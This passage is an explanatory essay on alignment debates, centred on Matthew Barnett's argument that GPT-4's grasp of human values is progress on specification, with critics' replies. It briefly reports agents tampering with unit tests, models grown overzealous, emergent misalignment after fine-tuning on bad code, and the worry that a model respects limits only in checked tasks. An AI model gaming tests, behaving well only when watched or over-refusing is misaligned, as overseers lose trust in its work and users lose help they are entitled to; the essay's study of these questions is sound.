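Shah also compared retargeting with methods that can use weaker tools. In *debate*, two AI systems argue in front of a human judge. If the tools could show only that one system was thinking about making pathogens, the other could point this out. Retargeting gains nothing from such a partial view, because researchers have to locate both the concept and the search process before they can connect them. Judging by the sources, retargeting is still a proposal, and no experiment has shown that it works on a capable system.

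### Whether language models' grasp of values counts as progress

In 2023 Matthew Barnett argued that one part of the problem had become easier than some prominent researchers expected. His *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* addresses Yudkowsky, Nate Soares and Rob Bensinger of MIRI. Barnett pointed out that GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, could distinguish good outcomes from bad ones about as reliably as an average person, and did so in plain text that anyone could check. In effect, people now had a function that scores outcomes, which earlier writers had struggled to specify.

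Barnett's claim was about specification. He argued that when a machine outputs judgments of right and wrong, people can use those judgments as a target, and that it would not have been enough for the distinction to be encoded somewhere in the machine's weights. He did not claim that MIRI had expected AI systems to be unable to understand human values, or that GPT-4 cared about them.

The most common reply was that a system can understand human values accurately and still pursue something else. One critic argued that this might happen because reality corrects a system's wrong beliefs, which lead to wrong predictions, but nothing comparable corrects its preferences. Another critic recalled predicting, in late 2021 or early 2022, that language models would find ethical questions no harder than other questions, and so was not surprised by GPT-4. A supporter of Barnett answered that GPT-3 had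 already appeared by then, whereas Barnett was asking how people had changed their minds over the whole period from 2007 to 2023.

One reader thought that Barnett used "human values" to mean what people say when asked, while MIRI's writers often meant what people would conclude after long, idealized reflection, which a model can't learn simply by copying typical answers. Barnett replied that humanity doesn't need the second kind of values in full to survive advanced AI. He also asked his critics to name a moral judgement that humans can make but language models still couldn't make by 2028.

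Barnett seems right that this is progress on specification. A model that can answer such questions makes a great deal of written evidence usable, so people have far fewer bits to supply. But his function is reliable on the kinds of outcomes people usually ask about, while a system that maximised its scores would tend to select outcomes it scores too highly, as in the example of choosing the best of 1,000 responses. One of the critics also estimated that picking something worth optimizing for was less than 20% of the alignment problem.

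### Knowing a limit and keeping to it

In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, Barnett also responds to the objection that a model may understand morality without caring about it. He accepts that GPT-4's apparently ethical nature could be fake, but finds it more plausible that alignment generalizes well, as many other properties of trained models do. He concedes that this doesn't show that systems smarter than humans will be easy to align, but he considers it significant evidence.

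A commenter on *A case for AI alignment being difficult* makes a similar argument, saying that training on feedback brings a model's answers reasonably well into line with the values its developers intend, even on requests that are very unlikely to have appeared in training. The commenter adds that models had lately become overzealous. That is a small failure of aiming, because the developers presumably did not want a model that was too cautious.

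Other evidence suggests that a system can have information about human values without acting on it. Before post-training, a language model already contains a great deal of information about what people praise and forbid, but it doesn't yet behave as a helpful assistant. In emergent misalignment, a little fine-tuning on bad code makes a model behave badly in other areas too, but is unlikely to erase its information about medicine or morality. Marklund and colleagues mention reports of agents that tampered with unit tests. If asked, those agents would probably have answered that a programmer should not do this.

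Tests of what a system knows can be misleading about what it will do. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of the actions available to a system are allowed and half are forbidden. When asked about an action, it always answers correctly, so each answer gives one bit of information about whether that action is allowed. When it works on tasks, it takes every allowed action, but also 20% of the forbidden ones because they help it finish. Observing whether it takes an action then gives only 0.61 bits about whether that action is allowed. Asking more questions would not reveal this difference, and teaching the system which actions are forbidden would not help, because it already knows.

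Training the system on its behaviour might reduce the 20%, but it would be hard to tell why. The system may have come to care about the limit, or it may have learned to respect it only in the kinds of tasks that developers check. It would behave the same way in those tasks in either case, so developers would need to test it on different kinds of tasks or have a way to look inside the network.

The dispute is partly about what would count as evidence. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, complain that their critics offer no standard argument and no single text to respond to. One reader objected that accepting only empirical evidence was a mistake. Experiments on current models can show whether training changes what a system does in situations that people can test. The critics worry mainly about a system capable enough to act where nobody can test it first,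 and there both sides have to rely on arguments about how far the results will generalize.
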